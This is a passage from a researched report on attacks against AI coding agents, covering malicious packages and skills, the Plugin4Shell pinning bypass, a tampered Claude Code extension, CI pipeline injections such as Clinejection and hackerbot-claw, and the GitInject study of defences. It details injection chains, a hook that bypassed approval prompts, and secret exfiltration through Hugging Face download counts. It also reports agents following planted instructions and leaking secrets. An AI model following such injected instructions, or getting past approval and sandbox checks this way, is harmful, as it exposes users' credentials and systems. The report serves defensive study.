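Provenance offers even less protection when an attacker controls the real repository. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that an attacker used a maintainer's account to change a release workflow and publish malware on 9 September 2026. The package's name, publisher and provenance were valid. The attackers who hijacked Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June also got past these checks. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they published from temporary branches (separate copies of the code within the repository)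 without touching the protected main branch.

### What each control stops

IT Brew's *Developer tips* recommends four controls:

- a release-age delay, which makes new versions unavailable for 24 to 72 hours
- an allowed list, which limits installations to packages that someone has approved
- a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses, including dependencies
- disabled install scripts

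Their value depends on when the malicious code appears and when it runs. The table applies them to the attacks above and to codexui-android, a working tool for Codex. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports that this package stole users' login tokens for a month.

| Attack | 72-hour delay | Allowed list | Lockfile with a clean version | Install scripts disabled |
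|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware under an invented name | Only if someone detects it in time | Yes | No, the package is new to the project | Only if it runs during installation |
| PromptMink | No | Yes, unless someone approves the bait and its dependencies | No, the package is new to the project | No |
| Red Hat packages | Probably | No, if already approved | Yes | Yes |
| GHAPPIER | Yes | No, if already approved | Yes | No |
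| codexui-android | No | No, if already approved | Yes | No |

A delay works well against hijacked packages that defenders find quickly, such as the GHAPPIER release, which was the latest version for less than 36 minutes. But the campaign behind `function-color` went unnoticed for about two years. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions.

Disabling install scripts no longer stops all malicious packages, because attackers have moved their code elsewhere. It would have blocked the Red Hat malware, which ran during installation according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, and the script in a fake Codex package recorded in OSV's *MAL-2026-10399* (2026). But GHAPPIER did not run until the user started the program.

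Lockfiles protect projects from unexpected updates, but an agent that adds or updates a package normally changes the lockfile too. If the agent does this while a malicious version is available, the lockfile pins that version for everyone else on the project.

Of the four, only the allowed list returns the choice of package to a person. That choice has to cover dependencies too, because a reviewer who examined only PromptMink's bait package would have found no malware.

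Bagmar and Saraf built a fifth control, a program that checks a package's name, source and version before Claude Code can install it. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried and wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. The one it missed was the suggestion in an error message, which every agent had refused anyway. However, they tested it on the attacks they had designed it to catch. It also examines only direct pip commands, so an agent can bypass it by installing packages another way.

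An agent with permission to change settings could also turn off some of these controls. Guillaume Valadon of the security firm GitGuardian therefore recommends in IT Brew that companies enforce delays and lists of allowed packages on an internal mirror, a server that supplies packages in place of the public registry. Companies would also have to block direct access to other package sources, because a poisoned README could otherwise lead the agent to bypass the mirror.

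## Plugins, skills, tool servers and editor extensions

Developers install add-ons for their coding agents as well as packages for the software they are writing. An add-on might give the agent a company's coding style rules or connect it to a database. Add-ons often stay active across projects, so a malicious one can interfere with work unrelated to why the developer installed it.

### What each add-on contains and who checks it

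| Add-on | Contents | Permissions | How it changes | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin | Any mix of hooks, scripts, commands, skills and tool-server settings | The user's, sometimes limited by the agent's sandbox | Automatic updates by default in Claude Code and Codex | The marketplace, if it reviews plugins at all |
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files | The agent's | A new copy, or a change to a page it links to | Often nobody, apart from automatic scanners |
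| Local tool server | A program on the developer's machine | The user's | A new version of its package | Often nobody |
| Remote tool server | A program on someone else's machine | Its operator's, plus any access the user grants | Whenever its operator likes | Its operator |
| Editor extension | A program that runs inside the editor | The user's | Often automatic updates | The extension marketplace |

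In a guide for maintainers of Claude Code plugins, Red Hat warns that a plugin's hooks and scripts run with all the user's permissions and without a sandbox. The user consents once, at installation. After that, a skill can call a command, the command can run a script, and the script can contact a tool server, all without further consent. Red Hat also cites a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a malicious hook bypassed the user approval prompt and an injection then sent out the user's files.

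Codex is stricter in some respects. Vaughan explains in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that Codex plugins inherit the sandbox of the session in which they run. But Codex can't give an untrusted plugin less access than a trusted one in the same session. The sandbox also may not restrict a plugin's tool servers, since, according to Bolin's account of Codex, it covers only the built-in shell tool.

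Plugins are also becoming easier to move between agents. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Vercel and the company behind Cursor published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for bundles of skills and tool-server settings. Developers can use it to release a plugin without repackaging it for each agent, and attackers can presumably do the same with a malicious plugin.

A plugin can create an opening for attackers even if its author means well. Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through a trusted channel. Anyone who planted such a file in a repository could steer the agent of a Hookify user who opened that repository. Red Hat reports that Pluto Security tested five of these files, all worded like ordinary project conventions, on Claude Opus 4.6. The model leaked secrets in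 all five cases and flagged none of the files as an injection. Anthropic closed the report, saying the user had agreed to trust the folder. It gave the same response to TrustFall.

### How Plugin4Shell got around pinning

Reviewing a plugin offers little protection if its author can change the code afterward. Marketplaces can prevent this by pinning each plugin to the commit that a reviewer approved. They specify the commit by its hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code.

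In September 2026, the security firm AIR disclosed a way around this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. It called the flaw Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how it works in the first three:

1. A reviewer approves a plugin, and the marketplace records the hash of the approved commit.
2. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository adds a branch that contains different code. The attacker names the branch after the approved hash.
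3. The agent downloads the repository and asks git, the program that manages the code's history, for the approved hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and it chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the approved commit.

Gemini CLI had a different fault in how it fetched commits, with the same result. None of the four agents checked that the code on disk came from the requested commit. According to Constantin, the check takes one line of code.

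The attack works only if the repository's host allows branch names like this. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that GitHub refuses such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers accept them. A developer can fall victim without being careless, by installing a reviewed and pinned plugin from a trusted marketplace.

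Automatic updates make the flaw worse. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty step. When the marketplace approves a new version and moves the pin to it, the attacker's code can reach everyone who already has the plugin, which is why AIR calls the attack "zero-click". The attacker has to wait for the pin to move, but could probably trigger that by submitting a harmless update for review.

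AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. They responded as follows:

| Agent | Response by the time AIR published |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google had retired the product and did not plan to fix it |

The Copilot case is disputed. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub pointed to its ban on branch names that imitate hashes, and the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. The ban protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but because the agent picks the wrong code, only a check in the agent protects users wherever a plugin is hosted.

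Google's decision leaves every existing copy of Gemini CLI exposed for as long as people use it. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent, which lacks the pinning system that the attack exploits. Switching avoids this flaw, but not having pinning does nothing to ensure that a plugin stays the same after review.

It is unclear how widely marketplaces used pinning. Red Hat wrote in August that Claude Code's plugin marketplace offered no way to pin a version, which conflicts with AIR's account. Practice may differ between marketplaces. Red Hat advises maintainers to point users to a fixed release instead of a branch that keeps changing.

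### Turning a trusted add-on against its users

To exploit a flaw like Plugin4Shell, an attacker first needs control of an add-on that people use. AIR used a harmless skill called brand-landingpage to test how easily a newcomer could attract users. The skill claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes how AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. Every skill scanner AIR tried marked it as safe. AIR reports that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts, and collected only the users' email addresses.

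The Hacker News (2026) urges scepticism about these figures because they come from AIR alone, and AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. It also advises companies to check the pages a skill links to as well as the skill itself, because someone can change those pages after a scanner has approved the skill.

Instead of advertising a skill, an attacker can take over one that already has users. In separate research, AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers. Help Net Security reports that they reached 134,000 agents, an average of about 145 each. The new owners could have attacked all of these agents, but the figures don't show how many of the skills did any harm.

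According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, attackers copied real skills under similar names on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. They kept the copies harmless while downloads accumulated, then added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though Zenity, which discovered the campaign, stresses that these are downloads, not separate victims. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete the copies on their own machines.

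### How often agents agree to follow a malicious skill

A malicious skill's written instructions can be the attack, even if the skill contains no program. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind TrojanForge, tested such instructions on a large scale in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*.

The researchers took 471 commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a "preflight" step that the agent had to run before any coding. The researchers then asked the agent, which could run commands without approval, to review the available skills and then build a simple web app.

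| Agent | Model | Completed runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | gemini-3-flash | 2,816 | 95.5–96.1% |
| Qwen Code | qwen3-coder-plus | 2,813 | 71.6–74.0% |

The ranges come from scoring the same transcripts in two ways. The lower figures count the attacks that three other language models judged successful by vote. The higher figures also count attacks that the vote missed, even though the transcript contained a clear promise to run the command.

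In these rates, an attack counted as successful once the agent stated that it would run the command. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 completed runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their test setup, which cut each run off after 120 seconds and used a restrictive sandbox. That is plausible, but the study therefore measured how readily agents agree to a malicious step, and how often a developer's machine would be harmed remains unknown.

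The attack success rate for Qwen Code was hard to measure. One of the three judge models classified 94.8% of the attacks as successful, and another classified 22.4% as successful. The researchers then had a person label a sample of the disputed transcripts without seeing the models' votes, which led to an estimate of 70.9%.

The wording of the skill files probably matters a great deal too. Yang and colleagues consider the preflight label a cautious choice and treat their rates as a lower bound on the risk. Tests of rule files by Liu and colleagues suggest otherwise, because those attacks stopped working once a similar label was removed. Less forcefully worded skill files might therefore work much less often.

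Attacks that failed seldom did so because the agent noticed them. Agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 1.99% of all runs. In failed attacks, they more often never mentioned the preflight step, or mentioned it and went on with the web app. Qwen Code skipped the step in 74 runs because it seemed irrelevant to the task. It agreed to send data out in only 38.5% of the relevant runs, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

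The study did not include Claude Code or Codex, but Saban's malicious skill file worked in most runs on both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Success rates in other studies vary widely. In SkillHarm, as summarised by Vaughan, 86.3% of attacks succeeded when the payload was fixed and 69.3% when the skill quietly changed its own contents after installation. In another study, attacks hidden in a skill's code examples got past strong defences 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

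### Malicious skills in public registries

Since Yang and colleagues created their own malicious skills, their results do not show how likely a developer is to encounter one. They cite an audit that confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills from community registries as malicious, or about 0.16%. They also cite research called ToxicSkills, which found critical security flaws in 13.4% of the skills on ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent. The second figure is much higher at least partly because a skill can have a critical flaw without being malicious.

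ToxicSkills also found active malware on ClawHub, including a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious skills reportedly found in February 2026, around the time of that campaign, which is more than seven times the number in the audit. Such counts depend on the registry, the date and the definition of malicious. They are also a poor guide to how many people installed something harmful, because one attacker can upload hundreds of skills that hardly anybody uses.

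Many security scanners examine only source code, so they miss malicious instructions written as prose in a skill. Red Hat gives the example of an attacker adding a few lines to an otherwise genuine skill that checks a project's configuration. The lines tell the agent to read the user's cloud keys first, supposedly to choose the right settings, and to include the keys in a request to a web address.

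A reviewer could catch this by asking why a skill that checks one project file needs cloud keys. Red Hat sees no automated defence, so it recommends that a person read every skill file as carefully as code that runs with full permissions. *SkillGate* proposes an automated defence, a program that classifies each skill before it reaches the agent. Such a program would have to recheck each skill after every change, or it would miss skills that turn malicious later, as some on skills.sh did.

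### A tool server that could run code on the user's machine

Pinning a local tool server keeps its own package from changing unnoticed, but many public repositories leave their tool servers unpinned. Pinning can't prevent unnoticed changes to a remote server, because the operator can change what the server returns at any time without altering a file on the user's machine.

People who connect an agent to a remote server expect it to answer requests, and have no reason to think it can run programs on their own computer. A flaw in OpenCode made this possible on Windows. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 and worked during login:

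1. The user connects OpenCode to a malicious server, which requires a login.
2. The server supplies a web address for the login page.
3. OpenCode gives the address to a component that opens it through PowerShell, a Windows program that runs commands.
4. The component does not mark the whole address as plain text, so PowerShell runs part of it as a command.

The attack doesn't involve the language model and, like SQL injection, has a reliable fix. OpenCode needed a newer version of the component, which quotes the address correctly.

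The security firm Pillar Security privately reported the flaw to OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, at the end of August 2026. About a month later, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". But it fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September, without a security notice or a CVE identifier. Pillar Security published its report on 19 October and warned that ordinary vulnerability scanners would not flag the copies that companies needed to update.

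Anomaly's position is reasonable for local servers, which can already run any code that the user can. A remote server can't run code on the user's machine unless the agent mistakenly allows it. If remote servers are outside the threat model, users have to trust each server's operator as much as they trust the author of a program they install.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

Attackers now use the names of popular coding agents to spread malicious editor extensions. In January 2026, someone published a fake extension for Moltbot, the agent later renamed OpenClaw, on Microsoft's official VS Code marketplace. Moltbot had no genuine VS Code extension. The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) reports that the extension ran each time the editor started and installed a remote desktop program that the attacker could use.

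Microsoft restricts its marketplace to its own products, so Cursor and several other editors can't use it. Many of these editors rely on Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation. Pluto Security (2026) found a campaign of copied extensions on Open VSX, many named after AI products such as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Pluto linked 43 versions directly to the same malware.

Checking the publisher might have helped users avoid such fakes, but it would not have helped on 29 October 2026, when Cursor's own marketplace distributed a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to Cursor's notice, as reported in Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026), this lasted from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, or roughly 11 hours. Cursor put the number of affected users at up to 5,000, but the number who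 lost control of their machines is probably much lower.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes an analysis by the security firm Phorion. The attackers had added their code to the start of the extension's main file and apparently left the rest intact. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the user had typed anything. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the machine, then tried to connect the machine to the attacker's server through an SSH tunnel, retrying about once a minute. It also set itself to restart after a reboot.

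The malware sent the attacker details such as the computer's name, the user's Git email address and the public IP address. It also sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, but not their values. This gave the attacker a list of the machines most worth searching by hand.

The attacker probably couldn't log in to most of them. The planted key works only if the machine is running an SSH service, and the malware often failed to start one. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* explains the mistakes:

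- On macOS, the malware checked whether remote login was off, but without administrator rights. It received an error message instead of an answer and skipped the step that would have turned remote login on.
- On Windows, it tried to install an SSH service through a Unix program that Windows does not normally include.

According to Cursor's notice, starting the service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines. But this did not protect developers who already had remote login switched on, and the backdoor would also start working if someone turned remote login on later.

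Microsoft's own analysis, published on 30 October, confirmed the planted key, the attempted tunnel and the steps to survive a restart, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Microsoft also confirmed with Anthropic that the attackers had not broken into Anthropic's systems, and found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm. Phorion reported finding one on Open VSX, but Manifold Security's head of research disputes this. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor did not explain how the attackers got into its marketplace.

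The editor ran the malicious code itself. The attack needed no prompt injection and didn't use Claude, so neither a more careful model nor Claude Code's permission prompts would have stopped it. By contrast, a malicious extension for the security scanner Trivy launched the coding agents on the victim's machine, according to Pillar Security.

Cursor removed the extension, closed the marketplace while it looked for other tampered extensions, and found none. It replaced its access keys, rebuilt the marketplace and worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. Uninstalling the extension isn't enough to protect users, because the malware leaves separate scripts that keep running. Cursor advises users to disconnect affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and use a different computer to replace every credential those machines could reach.

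## Agents in automated review and build pipelines

A coding agent can also run with no developer present. Many projects run one in their CI/CD pipeline, where it starts whenever somebody opens an issue or a pull request, to sort the issue or review the code. *GitInject* reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the pipeline version of Claude Code, 2,200 to OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 to Google's.

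In a pipeline, an attacker can start the agent by posting malicious text, rather than waiting for a developer to open a poisoned project on a laptop, and can post again with different wording if the first attempt fails. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, quote Anthropic's test results, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5.

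Nobody approves individual commands in an automated pipeline, so the maintainers must decide in advance which tools the agent may use. The agent's answer usually appears as a public comment, which can expose a stolen secret. The runner also holds a temporary GitHub token, often with permission to change the repository, and sometimes has credentials for publishing the software.

### From an issue title to Cline's publishing credentials

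Cline is an open-source coding agent with about 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code read each new issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow may have looked fairly safe because its token could not change any code.

Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how an attacker could get from there to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software:

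1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title resembles an error message and tells Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package. The package's address seems to point to Cline's own repository, but it leads to code in the attacker's fork, which is a copy of the repository under another account. An installation script then runs the attacker's code on the runner.
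3. That code fills the repository's cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. The cache stores downloaded packages so that later builds don't have to fetch them again. When it is full, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest.
4. The attacker's code saves altered packages under the names of the deleted ones.
5. That night, Cline's release workflow loads the altered packages. They run with access to the credentials for npm, Microsoft's VS Code marketplace and Open VSX.

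The limits on the first workflow's token did not help, because both workflows shared the cache. The nightly credentials could also publish Cline's regular releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and wrote to Cline several more times without getting a useful reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

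### The unauthorised release on 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used an exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company had deleted the wrong token eight days earlier, then checked npm's list of the organisation's tokens, which did not show the exposed one. Khan had also forwarded an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working credentials, and Cline had replied that it had revoked them all.

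Cline CLI 2.3.0 differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent. It was available for about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security firm StepSecurity's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. But the token used to publish this version could also have published malware.

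The attacker did not learn the method from Khan's article. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, 12 days before the article appeared. Its title closely followed one that Khan had used in a test copy of the repository, which he had left public. The evidence for the rest of the attack is thinner:

| Step | What Khan showed | Evidence from the real attack |
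|---|---|---|
| Injection through an issue title | Claude ran his code in every attempt on a copy of the repository | The issue of 28 January |
| Cache poisoning | He described it, having used the technique on other projects | Nightly builds failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's own cache-poisoning tool |
| Theft of credentials | He described it | The anonymous email of 10 February |
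| Unauthorised release | He warned that it was possible | Version 2.3.0 |

This sequence fits Khan's chain well, but nobody has published a log of Claude following the instructions in the January issue or of the token leaving the runner. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method of the theft was unconfirmed. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, because the release was harmless and the same account had just tested a New Relic repository set up for such experiments.

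Cline has since dropped AI triage, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with Trusted Publishing. Rizwan describes the old arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Later that month, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking pipelines at many organisations. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Hamsen and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog counted 16 pull requests and two issues from the account across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March 2026.

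Most of these attacks did not involve an AI agent at the target. GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks. The `pull_request_target` trigger makes those secrets available, which is dangerous if the workflow runs code from the fork. Other workflows copied a branch or file name into a shell command, so an attacker could run a command by putting it in the name.

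Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, describes seven targets:

| Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Code in a quality-check script | Ran and sent out a token that could change the repository |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Command in a version script | Ran |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Code in a setup step | Ran and led to a takeover of the repository |
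| A Datadog code scanner | Command in a file name | Ran, with little damage |
| A Microsoft AI project | Command in a branch name | Disputed |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Command in a branch name | The shell began to process it, but a decoding error stopped it |
| Ambient Code's platform | Malicious CLAUDE.md file | Claude Code refused to follow it |

InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that the attacker ran code in five of the seven repositories. Sharma's article gives the number as four, five and six in different places. The evidence is strong for the first four repositories in the table. Sharma thinks the Microsoft attack probably worked, because one step took more than two minutes instead of milliseconds, but Cohen (2026) calls it unconfirmed in *Hackerbot-Claw*.

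The attacks on Trivy and Datadog began similarly, but Trivy suffered far more damage. Its workflow held a token that worked across its owner's organisation. The attacker used the token to make the repository private, delete 97 releases and publish a tampered editor extension. At Datadog, the attacker could only add a separate branch with a harmless change. Organisation-wide rules prevented workflows from changing the main branch or approving pull requests, and the attacker could not reach any critical secrets.

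Datadog detected the attack quickly but did not contain it in time. The first malicious command ran 17 seconds after the pull request opened, and the alert arrived 16 seconds later. That command failed, but a second one worked 18 minutes afterwards, before Datadog had fixed the vulnerability.

Hackerbot-claw was probably less autonomous than it claimed. Cohen found delays as short as 11 seconds between copying a project and uploading the first change, which points to automation. But the account's own workflows were also started manually ten times, across four working sessions. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks.

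### Claude Code refuses a planted instruction file

The attack on Ambient Code targeted an AI reviewer. The attacker's pull request replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to deface the README, commit the change and post a false approval. The workflow loaded this file as the project's own guidance. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the instructions and put a warning at the top of its review. About 12 minutes later, the attacker submitted a subtler version that resembled an ordinary review policy, and Claude refused to follow that too.

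The workflow also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests. Even if the attack had deceived the model, the model couldn't have changed the README. It could still have posted the false approval, because the workflow allowed it to write comments.

Claude also rejected two malicious issues in Datadog's main repository. One contained instructions to label every open issue, and the other contained instructions to edit the file that determines who must review changes. Hamsen and colleagues found that a successful injection there would not have exposed sensitive secrets or let the attacker alter the code.

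These refusals are encouraging, but the instructions were fairly easy to spot. They involved vandalism that a reviewer would have no reason to commit, and one issue included an explicit command for Claude to ignore all previous instructions.

### Flaws in the AI companies' own pipelines

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the companies' own repositories, which used the agents' default configurations. A stranger could start an attack with a single issue, according to *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026).

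The attacks combined prompt injection with mistakes in the harness. Anthropic had to fix three versions of its problem:

- Claude Code could upload changes without asking, and 23 checks screened its commands for signs of an attack. They missed an option that makes the upload command start another program.
- After Anthropic restricted the terminal, Meged found a file-reading command that the harness approved automatically and did not confine to the project folder. The secrets it read then appeared in the run's published report.
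- After Anthropic closed that outlet, Meged used Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models that the agent could visit without permission. The site publishes download counts. Meged created 64 repositories there, one for each possible character, and had the agent fetch the one that matched each character of the secret in turn. The changing counts spelled out the secret.

Google had removed secrets from the process in which Gemini CLI ran commands, but those commands could still read them from its parent process. OpenAI's workflow ran two agents in sequence. The first read the untrusted issue without access to a token, and the second held a token but received only a checked result. But both worked in the same folder, so the first agent could write an AGENTS.md file that the second would load as guidance.

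OpenAI fixed this by giving each agent a separate copy of the project. Every project that adopts one of these agents also inherits any such flaws in the agent's harness.

### Eleven attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* measures how agents respond to such attacks in working pipelines. For each run, its software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow and submits a pull request or issue containing the attack. It then checks the outcome, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. When an attack aimed to corrupt a review, a language model graded the result and the researchers checked every reported verdict by hand.

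The study, first released in June 2026 and since revised, covers eleven attacks on workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Most of the attacks were attempts to steal a credential or get a flawed change past the reviewer. One was an attempt to list the owner's private repositories, and another was an attempt to run up the owner's bill. Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model, and each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

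The researchers took the GitHub workflows from the providers' published examples and changed only Google's. They gave it the riskier `pull_request_target` trigger so that it could review outsiders' pull requests with access to repository secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

An attacker can place the instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, or in an instruction file that the pull request adds. The runner fetches the proposed version of the project, including the new file, and the harness loads it as guidance much as it would on a developer's machine. The results, which leave out the billing attack, show how much the placement matters:

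| Model | Attacks through pull request or issue text that succeeded | Attacks through an instruction file that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
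| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The researchers also tested identical instructions in the pull request text and in an instruction file. Among the seven models that followed an instruction file, the instructions worked in the file but failed in the pull request text in 10 of 14 comparisons. For example, all three Gemini models refused to reveal Google's API key when the request was in the pull request text, but complied when it was in a GEMINI.md file.

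The researchers had another model rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways each and tested the rewrites on Sonnet 4.5. Every version worked in an instruction file and none worked in the pull request text, so small changes in wording did not explain the difference.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks, so a model can learn not to follow every instruction in such a file. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, followed the instructions in both. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

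Sonnet 4.6's refusals at Ambient Code also suggest that newer Claude models are more careful, but *GitInject* used instructions that sounded much more like a real project's rules.

Both file attacks also worked outside GitHub, succeeding against Claude Code in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face. The attempt to steal a token through pull request text succeeded every time on Hugging Face but failed on GitHub and GitLab.

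### Why simulators missed the attacks

Many security tests give an agent simulated tools because setting up a real system for every run is slow. *GitInject* compared its results from real pipelines with those from three such simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, across 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the real pipelines, the attack succeeded in 14 of these cases and failed in 55.

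| Simulator | Real attacks detected | Failed attacks wrongly counted as successes | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed attacks because they lacked files that exist on a real runner. GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository leaves the run's token in a settings file. An injected agent that prints that setting on a real runner reveals the token. A simulator lacks the setting, so the same command prints nothing and the attack appears to have failed.

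AgentDojo produced false alarms because it did not reproduce the sandbox and network limits that stop some attacks in practice. GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack. In one experiment outside the main results, Claude followed malicious instructions in an error log in all five runs when the repository's owner submitted the text, but the workflow never started when an outsider submitted the same text.

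The agreement scores are misleading because most of the attacks failed. A test that labeled every case safe would agree with 55 of the 69 results, or 79.7%, the same score as InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Neither was designed for pipelines, and adding a realistic runner would probably narrow the gap.

### What five runs can show

*GitInject* ran each attack five times per model. On GitHub, the five runs always gave the same result. But with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for an attack's true success rate reaches as high as 43.4% when all five fail and as low as 56.6% when all five succeed.

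Suppose an attack works 20% of the time and each attempt is independent. It has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing five times in a row, so a model could easily appear to resist it. An attacker who submitted ten pull requests would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once.

None of the more than 50 combinations of attack, workflow and model on GitHub produced both successes and failures. Some should have if many of the true success rates were in this middle range, so it is unlikely that many were. This does not rule out a moderate success rate for any particular combination, including the file attacks on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

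### Which defences worked

The researchers tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the agents five harmless review tasks to measure how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Useful reviews completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token in the downloaded repository | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
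| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md, before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted contributors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Prevent the agent from merging changes | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Cheap combination: no stored token, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Full combination: the cheap one, for trusted contributors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

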